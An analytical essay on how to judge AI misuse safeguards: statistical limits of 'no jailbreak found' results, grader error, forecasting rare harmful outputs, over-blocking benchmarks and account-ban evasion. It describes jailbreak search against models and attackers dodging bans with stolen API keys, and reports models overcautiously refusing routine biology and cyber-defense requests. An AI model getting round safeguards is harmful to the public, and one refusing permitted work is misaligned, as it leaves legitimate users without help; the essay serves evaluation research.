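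The success rate doesn't stay constant either, because attackers learn. Someone who has spent 30 hours studying the refusals is more likely to succeed in the next hour than they were in their first. And once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, nearly every later attempt succeeds. So even if a constant rate would give 30 successes in 10,000 attempts, the actual number could be zero or thousands.

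Success also depends on skill, which varies between attackers. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's attack combinations broke Grok 4.5 far more often than random combinations of the same parts. An average success rate of 0.5% per participant could mean that everyone has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, or that one person in 200 succeeds every time. In either case, a test with 183 randomly chosen people would find no successful attack about 40% of the time. But in the second case, a criminal group that could identify and hire the right person would face almost no barrier.

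The most serious problem is that testers try only attacks that somebody has already thought of. If a thousand attempts with published techniques fail, that is evidence about how well the safeguards resist those techniques, but another thousand would add almost no evidence about how well they resist a new kind of attack.

A null result is still useful. Skilled testers who adapt to the system can search far better than random attempts would, so a month of failure by a good team may be stronger evidence than the rule of three suggests. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about the team, which can't be derived from the formula.

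### How FAR.AI turned zero into $14,200

In an appendix on costs, Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to their dollar estimates, which depend on how many combinations an attacker would have to try. They calculate that number by dividing the number of combinations tested by the expected number that would pass both the eight-request check and a 103-request test. The longer test is large enough to distinguish a technique that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%.

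If no combination passes, this calculation divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with 3, the largest expected number of successes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. With 1,000 random combinations, the attacker would then have to try about 333 on average to find one that passes, which would cost roughly $14,200.

The estimate also corrects for near-duplicates by comparing the techniques that successful combinations share. If two equally good jailbreaks share half of their distinctive techniques, the formula counts them as 1.33 separate jailbreaks instead of two, which raises the estimated search effort by half. Ten identical jailbreaks would count as one. This is a sensible way to count separate weaknesses, but it seems out of place in an estimate of search effort. An attacker who draws combinations at random will hit one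 of ten similar jailbreaks just as quickly as one of ten different ones.

The correction also doesn't change a null result, because it applies only to successes. There were no successes to compare for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the formula doesn't account for how similar the failures were.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but their formula gives a lower limit on the average cost, not on each attacker's cost. Even if the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would get lucky and spend less than $1,420.

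The bound also grows with the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations without success, the bound would have doubled for the same safeguards. FAR.AI labels a model's safeguards "Strong" above $5,000, so neither model would have received that label if the test had been a third as large. The bound is the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, even though the formula uses the price of attempts, which differs between models. Timm and colleagues don't explain this, which is another reason to treat the bound as rough.

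The condition "if a universal jailbreak exists" matters a great deal, because the test can't show whether the pool contains any. If it contains none, no amount of money would find one there. If it does contain some, they make up at most about 0.3% of it, but the pool has more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

A universal jailbreak could also exist outside the pool, where the $14,200 figure doesn't apply. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target, and the AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 through adaptive, grey-box testing. FAR.AI's result therefore supports only the claim that someone who searches this pool at random should expect to spend at least about $14,200.

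### Successes that the grader missed

A null result also depends on whether the grader would have recognised a success. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 answers. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split evenly between apparent successes and failures, and the other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The grader's miss rate was 23.6% (95% interval 18.7% to 29.3%), and its false-positive rate was 2.3%.

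Those are the figures after a second round, in which reviewers relabelled the 84 answers on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. Before this round, the miss rate was 28.5%. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured error rates but never raise them, because nobody rechecks answers that the grader and the labeller may both have got wrong. The real miss rate could easily be higher than 23.6%.

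The first labellers found five successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and the grader had missed all five. In the second round, the reviewers decided that none of the five was a real success. They may well have been right, but their decision is why the grader's miss rate on GPT models is unknown.

If the grader misses 23.6% of successes at random, the upper limit after 1,000 failed attempts rises only slightly, from 0.30% to 0.39% (0.30% divided by 0.764). The effect on universal jailbreaks is much larger, because a technique would have to actually work on about 98% of requests to reach FAR.AI's 75% bar.

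False positives are less of a problem for a null result than missed successes. A grader with a 2.3% false positive rate would raise about 23 false alarms in 1,000 failed attacks, which people can read and dismiss. Missed successes stay among the failures, which testers have little reason to read. So a team that reports zero successes should have people check a sample of the failures, starting with those closest to the pass mark.

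### Extrapolating from near misses

Some failed attempts come much closer to success than others, which the rule of three doesn't take into account. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than testers could send.

A model's answers vary between tries, so even a request that it nearly always refuses may have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each request in a small test, then extrapolate from the ten highest to larger numbers of requests. Testers could make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the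 method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

The method plots −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of requests and fits a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

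Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasting too low is the dangerous error because it makes a developer overconfident.

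Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't measure whether the model gives useful help. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of its tries were correct 75% of the time.

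The method assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Those are strong assumptions for misuse. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a commercial model may require extrapolating much further.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and found that rare harmful answers are common enough to matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when only its most predictable answer was counted, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when each was tried 10,000 times.

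Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 by making a deliberately unsafe version of each model, sampling from it, and weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial products rarely have.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by many orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Even so, they could accurately predict the worst case among requests treated as unseen. This was a fairly easy test, though, because they split 25 rewordings of each request at random, so nearly every request appeared in some form on both sides of the split.

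Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got less encouraging results when they applied Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to toxic prompts from real users. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the worst errors to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The ordinary prompts lay on a neat line, and no forecasting method could have predicted the attacks from those prompts alone. A new jailbreak is this kind of rare input, so tail extrapolation is least reliable for the attacks that developers most need to forecast.

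To fix this, they train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. On held-out data in that experiment, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also reduced the worst risk. But they trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can make the score less meaningful. All three groups studied models without classifiers or account bans, so their forecasts don't cover a full set of safeguards.

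### Does mathematics guarantee a bypass?

Some researchers argue that complete robustness is impossible, however much a developer tests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bases this argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced it as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

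The proof is short:

1. The set of prompts that a policy blocks is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Take a blocked prompt *x* and the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now imagine a program that searches through prompts and proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
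4. The program would have output a prompt that no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so no checker can ever verify the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many prompts.

This is a known form of Gödel's result, and the reasoning is fine up to this point. But the unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails would stop it. Every prompt in the proof belongs to the set that the policy blocks. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. A guardrail that blocks everything is a counterexample, since nobody can get a harmful answer past it.

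Vassilev's second theorem, for real systems with limits on prompt length, also has a problem. He claims that there is a true statement the checker can't verify, but in one of the theorem's two cases the statement about program length is false. He still counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem.

Other papers reach more modest conclusions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) accepts that a guard can block every forbidden output, but argues that under certain assumptions it must then also block infinitely many permitted ones. In principle, this limit disappears if outputs have a fixed maximum length. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. But a trained classifier is not such a list, because it also classifies inputs that nobody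 listed.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of null results. It argues that although one violation proves a program is unsafe, a thousand steps without one prove nothing about the next step. This is correct if "prove" is meant mathematically. The rule of three gives a weaker result, an upper limit on the violation rate that holds only if the sampling assumptions do.

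According to NIST, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates and plans for quick recovery, until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. This advice is sensible and much like OpenAI's stated aim, but it is separate from his theorem, which contains no prices, probabilities or attacker budgets and would hold whether the next bypass cost $10 or $10 billion. Every current system very likely has some bypass, but the reason to believe so is that testers keep finding them.

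### What a report of "no jailbreaks found" should include

To let a reader judge a null result, a report should state:

- how many attempts, people and hours the test involved, including people who gave up, and roughly how many different approaches they tried;
- how the developer chose and paid the testers, and what they could see of the safeguards;
- which kinds of attack the testers used, which they left out, and whether they could adapt;
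- what counted as a success, how often the grader misses real successes on this model, and how many apparent failures people read;
- how close the best attempt came;
- whether the same testers or tools could break a system known to be weaker, because a team that can't break anything will always report zero;
- when the test was due to end and what earlier rounds found, because a developer who fixes every weakness and publishes only the last round will also report zero;
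- the upper limit, with its unit and the set of attacks to which it applies.

FAR.AI published enough about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol to show what they establish. None of 1,000 attack combinations drawn at random from a pool of more than 100 million counted as a universal jailbreak, so with 95% confidence, no more than 0.3% of the pool would count as one. None of an expert's 500 combinations counted either, although many of them broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the attacks were fixed in advance. If the grader makes errors as often on Sol as on the older models, it could have rejected any technique that worked on fewer than about 98% of the requests.

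## How often do safeguards block legitimate users?

A developer can get a perfect red-teaming result by blocking nearly everything. Nobody won the full bounty against Anthropic's 2024 prototype, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Refusing or interrupting legitimate requests is called over-blocking, and a red-teaming result means little without a measurement of it.

*RefusalBench*, a 2026 benchmark of biology prompts, shows that models with similar refusal rates on dangerous prompts can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. Nine models each refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

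*RefusalBench* combines the two rates by subtracting the second from the first, which gives Grok 4.20 a score of at least 92 points and Kimi K2.6 at most 9. This works well for spotting models that refuse indiscriminately, but it treats a percentage point of missed attacks as equal to a percentage point of over-blocking. A developer worried about pandemics would give more weight to missed attacks, while one whose customers are mostly biologists would give more to over-blocking.

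### Moving the threshold

A classifier gives each exchange a score for how harmful it seems, and the system blocks exchanges that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. The same classifier can produce many different robustness results depending on the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on over-blocking before choosing thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers. They allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set looser limits of 5% for single-message WildChat conversations and for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Then they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. If they had allowed twice as much over-blocking, the same classifiers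 would probably have looked more robust.

A better classifier can block more misuse and fewer legitimate users. Sharma and colleagues found that training on a list of harmless topics as well as harmful ones made their classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because the classifiers learned to tell the two apart.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer has improved its classifier or just moved the threshold. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with a safety margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since rewritten the classifier's rules, retrained it and narrowed the margin, and that biology requests that triggered a switch to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but the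 announcement gives no catch rates from before and after the change. The drop could therefore reflect more accurate classification, more tolerance of risk, or both.

### Why almost every blocked request is innocent

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests and blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If ten of the 100 million were malicious and the classifier caught 95% of those, it would catch nine or ten, so at most one in 5,000 blocked requests would be malicious.

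Catching more attacks barely changes this. Even if the classifier caught all ten, only one blocked request in 5,000 would be malicious. Honest requests outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate on the honest ones accounts for nearly all blocks. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the classifier could make only nine or ten false alarms in 100 million requests.

The figure of ten is invented, and the real number could be much higher. Even with 1,000 malicious requests, though, about 98% of the blocked requests would be innocent, so a single block is weak evidence against a user.

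This is why developers use staged checks, in which a false alarm at the first stage only sends the request to a more accurate classifier. In the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues use a probe of the model's internal activations as the first stage. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In our example, 5.5 million requests would go to the second stage, which would refuse 50,000. If the probe refused requests instead of escalating them, it would block 110 times as many.

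This design saves compute because the probe needs very little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The design's weakness is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red teaming.

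Human review is practical only at the end of such a chain, because reviewing 50,000 blocked requests at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours and find nine or ten malicious ones.

### What the Constitutional Classifiers cost

After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues improved their training method and cut the refusal rate to about 1.74% of production traffic. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure is probably lower partly because this version guarded fewer subjects. The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

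Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also rebuilt the first-generation design and compared it with three newer ones:

| Design | Production queries refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
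| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with an activation probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures aren't comparable, although Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. The first is extra refusals per conversation for classifiers covering chemical weapons, and the second is refusals per query for classifiers covering four kinds of weapon. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation design, the drop is about 32%. But the final version refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it.

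The reduction in computing is much more impressive. The 40-fold figure compares the final version with the most compute-intensive design in the table. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final version uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also says the 0.05% applies to "harmless queries", while the paper counts all refused queries. This difference hardly affects the average because, as the base-rate example shows, nearly all of the refused queries were probably harmless.

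### Who gets blocked

An average of 0.05% is negligible for most people, but over-blocking affects some groups more than others. If 100,000 of the 100 million requests came from virologists and all 50,000 blocked requests were theirs, the classifier would refuse half of what they asked while the average stayed at 0.05%.

Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, which is much harder. The classifiers also blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' chemistry conversations, about nine times the increase for traffic in general. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the mistakes seem to come from small classifiers' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

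The early version of Fable 5 was far stricter. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave it medical and biological questions with known answers and counted refusals separately from mistakes. It refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which are modeled on US medical licensing exams, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, whose questions are about research abstracts. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of either set. Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science, not patient care.

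On RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of questions. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused questions more neutrally, the model still refused 90.7% of them. Many of these questions described children with inherited metabolic disorders, which have no obvious connection to weapons. The refusals were also inconsistent. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, the model diagnosed two and refused to diagnose the third.

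These tests came before the August update, which Anthropic expected to help most with everyday health and clinical questions. Professional biologists gained much less, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development because it blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

When a model works as an agent, one refusal can ruin a long task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and agent software on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 tasks that hid a hazard in attached data, such as a protein file describing a toxin. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most systems refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

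That reversal is partly due to the study's design, because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the hazardous ones were written to avoid them. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that their routine tasks are perfectly safe. Still, the difference in wording is realistic, since a real attacker would avoid alarming words and an antivenom researcher has to use them. Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could examine the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

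Researchers' accounts are consistent with these figures. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who co-wrote the benchmark, describes his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by the security non-profit NTI, suggest that safeguards often restrict beneficial uses of AI agents in biology. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user complains of blanket refusals for ordinary academic work and worries that scientists in countries such as Brazil will struggle to qualify for trusted access. Annoyed people are more likely to post, so these accounts help explain what over-blocking is like but not how common it is.

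### Benchmarks that count both mistakes

Results from BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, are more reassuring. The prompts fall into three groups: 249 about the most dangerous knowledge, 149 about dual-use research and 144 about harmless biology. Models should refuse the first group for everyone and the second for the general public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost all across 52 models. But nearly every model answered nearly every harmless prompt, and the lowest score on those prompts was 75%.

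On BioTIER, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. By this measure, Sol's biology safeguards were too permissive rather than too strict. SecureBio ran the test after OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations, so the version later released to the public might behave differently. BioTIER also doesn't yet test jailbreaks, so the 66% refusal rate applies only to plain requests.

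BioTIER and *BioSecBench-Refusal* define over-blocking differently, which may partly explain why they seem to disagree about whether it is common. If a public chatbot refuses to help with a published dual-use experiment, BioTIER may count that as correct, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts it as refusing routine work. BioTIER's benign prompts also include ordinary biology that few classifiers would mistake for an attack. The over-blocking SecureBio found was mostly on topics bordering on dangerous subjects, where many specialists work.

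SecureBio also found that the trade-off changes over time. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the prompts it should refuse, without refusing more harmless ones. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse at refusing dangerous prompts. Reports of over-blocking scores should therefore include the test date as well as the model name.

Scale AI's *FORTRESS* benchmark pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, the adversarial prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one might ask about the crime's history. The risk score is the average share of harmful rubric items in a model's answers, and the over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts it refuses.

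| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than o3 on safety, within the margin of error, but refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku was less safe than o3 and also refused more harmless prompts. Scale AI last updated this ranking in September 2025, and these models are now old. Measuring both safety and refusals of harmless prompts is still a good design because a model can't do well on both by refusing a whole subject.

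### Ten times more blocking in cybersecurity

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. It concedes that this can inconvenience benign users, so it lets them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the blocked requests were legitimate, so the tenfold figure is better evidence that the safeguards are cautious than that they are accurate. If the old safeguards already caught more than a tenth of the attacks, the new ones couldn't catch ten times as many from the same traffic, and some of the increase would have to come from requests that only resemble attacks.

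The retry option makes each mistake less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But it helps least when a defender needs the stronger model to find a subtle flaw. Automated systems may not get a fallback. When Okonkwo and colleagues used Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface, none of the 1,945 refused requests appeared to go to another model.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from defenders in a US competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack). The study counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals and didn't test separate classifiers, so these rates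 don't carry over to current products. They probably still refuse some defensive requests more often than others, because work such as malware analysis involves discussing malware.

Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mentions from those prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

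### Does blocking defenders cost more security than it buys?

Campbell and colleagues argue that safeguards can hinder defenders more than attackers, because attackers have alternatives. An attacker can use a model without safeguards or train the refusals out of an open one, while a company's security team usually has to use approved products. During a break-in, a defender may not have time to reword a refused question, and an automated defender may fail when a request is refused.

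Another reason OpenAI gives for broad access is that its tests suggest GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders therefore have a chance to repair their systems first, but that chance may shrink as models get better at attacking, and blocking too many defenders now could waste it.

One reason to block some requests is that attackers can use exactly the same words as defenders. If a model became more helpful whenever someone claimed to be authorised, attackers could bypass its safeguards very easily. Models' suspicion of such claims is therefore more reasonable than it looks, and verifying users outside the conversation is a better solution than trusting what they say. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that strict policies can badly reduce a model's value to defenders,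 but it also cites GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as evidence that failures to refuse can lead to real harm.

This case is stronger in biology, where Anthropic argues that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research and that one success could be catastrophic. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company described five incidents in which users evaded its regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. These incidents are evidence of concealment, but they don't show that all five users wanted weapons. Anthropic also says that the alternative to over-blocking was to delay Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, which would have denied it even to users whose requests weren't blocked.

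SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, so it doubts that strong safeguards offer much practical security if capable, permissive open models are available. A four-month lead could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix software, but it is much less useful against biological threats, because vaccines and treatments usually take far longer to develop.

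In the base-rate example, safeguards would interrupt about 5,300 honest requests for each malicious one they caught. As a rough estimate, if each interruption wasted $10 of someone's time, each catch would cost about $53,000. That is worth paying to stop a request that would have helped someone start a pandemic, but not to stop an attacker who can get the same basic malware from an open model a minute later. However, $10 is far too low for a defender who loses control of a hospital network while rewording a question. Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refused defenders, not how many break-ins followed, so the damage from those refusals, which matters most in the cyber dispute, is still a guess.

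## How can account bans, identity checks and rapid patching be evaluated?

Most red-teaming results leave out what would have happened to the attacker's account. Testers usually keep their accounts no matter how many alerts they set off. Many tests also end before a reviewer could investigate an account, or before the developer could patch a jailbreak found the previous day. Testing one account at a time also can't show whether the developer would notice that ten accounts belong to the same person.

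Account bans, identity checks and rapid patching could make a real attack much harder than the test suggests, but measuring how much harder requires different tests.

### Adding the cost of bans

Clymer and colleagues propose a separate "ban evaluation":

1. The main red team attacks all the other safeguards. The system tells testers whenever it would have banned them, but lets them carry on.
2. A different team tries to get new accounts despite the developer's identity checks, and records how long this takes.
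3. Experts adjust that time for illegal methods that the team can't try.
4. The developer adds the adjusted time to each main tester's total, once for every ban the tester would have received.

The main testers still have a reason to avoid attention, because every ban makes their attack look slower.

Suppose a search for a universal jailbreak takes 200 hours and sets off 10,000 alerts, and the developer bans each account after 20 alerts. The attacker would go through 500 accounts. If each replacement takes two hours, the bans add 1,000 hours and make the search six times as long.

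The developer could instead ban accounts after five alerts, which would raise the number of accounts to 2,000. But the stricter rule would also increase over-blocking, because a malware analyst who sets off one false alarm a week would lose their account after five weeks instead of 20.

Adding the same amount of time to an attack for every ban is a simplification. An attacker gets faster at setting up accounts with practice, but by the hundredth account the developer may have noticed a shared payment card or device and banned the whole group at once. It would be better to measure how long the first, tenth and hundredth accounts take to set up. Bans also take time, partly because OpenAI, for example, sends some accounts to human reviewers. If a review takes three days, the attacker keeps access during that time.

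Bans also hinder people searching for a jailbreak much more than people using one that already works. If the finished jailbreak sets off one alert per 100 requests, a novice who needs 50 answers probably won't come close to a ban. The person who found it may have lost 500 accounts, but people who copy it don't have to repeat the search. A developer should therefore estimate separately how much bans hinder each group.

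### Resold accounts and stolen keys

The 1,000 hours in the example assume that the attacker personally opens every account. Other ways of getting access could be much cheaper. The prices and times here are invented, but the arithmetic shows how sensitive the result is:

| Source of accounts | Bans | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens each one, taking two hours | 500 | 1,000 hours |
| The attacker buys each one for $20, taking ten minutes | 500 | $10,000 and 83 hours |
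| A reseller spreads the requests evenly over 1,000 accounts | None, at ten alerts per account | The reseller's fee |

Even the second option would fit within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice. The third defeats the ban rule completely, unless the developer notices the same attack coming from many accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, and session tokens, which keep a user logged in. They often sell both to fraudulent resellers, who rotate through them until each runs out. One hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

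An identity check at sign-up doesn't help in these cases, because an honest customer has already passed it. The hacktivist also rotated between stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' own, which makes it harder to spot a suspicious pattern in any one account. When the developer does act, the ban or reset affects the victim, and the attacker moves to the next key.

Honest intermediaries cause a milder version of this problem. A company that builds a product on a developer's model may send requests from thousands of people through one account, so banning the account would cut off all of them. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic so that it can act against one end user. This is a good idea, but it seems to be optional, and it works only as well as the company's own checks on its users.

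Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for each set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, since the supply and price of stolen accounts can change while the checks stay the same. The team should also try to get access through resellers and other companies' products as well as the developer's own sign-up page.

### Trusted access

Identity checks have a second use, which is to decide who gets capabilities that the public can't have. In 2026, OpenAI had two such programmes for its GPT-5.6 models:

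| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| What OpenAI checks | Identity, and whether the applicant qualifies as a defender or other legitimate user | The institution and its intended use |
| What it unlocks | Work such as checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware and validating patches, in authorised environments | Some higher-risk, dual-use biology help |
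| What remains | Monitoring, and blocks on the most dangerous help | The same |

Individual members of the cyber programme must turn on Advanced Account Security, or they lose access to the most capable models for cyber work. This makes sense because a trusted account is much more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI describes its vetting but gives no figures for how often it admits the wrong people or how often someone steals a member's account.

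An identity system built for one purpose may not be able to enforce a different rule at short notice, as Anthropic found when export controls on Claude Fable 5 depended on users' nationality. Nationality is harder to verify than whether a customer is a real person, so this difficulty doesn't mean Anthropic's other checks were weak.

Anthropic also reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group stole an AI vendor's keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. This is encouraging, although Anthropic can report only the attempts that it or others noticed. The same group had automated the identity checks needed to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces.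 This shows that professional criminals have experience with identity checks, although these weren't Anthropic's.

A developer could test trusted access by submitting false applications and counting how many its staff approve. It could also give testers a trusted account and measure how much harmful help they get before anyone intervenes. The second test would cover both a stolen account and a vetted employee who turns out to be malicious.

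### Rapid response

Rapid patching assumes that occasional safeguard failures are acceptable if the developer fixes them quickly enough. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a system that resists every attack from the start. The developer detects a new jailbreak, reproduces it, patches the safeguards and retests them.

Peng and colleagues tested rapid patching on three models, using six known jailbreak strategies. They showed the defences one successful example of each strategy, and a language model then generated 1,000 imitations aimed at various harmful requests. The best of the five defences used these imitations to retrain a classifier that checks the user's input. It cut the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%.

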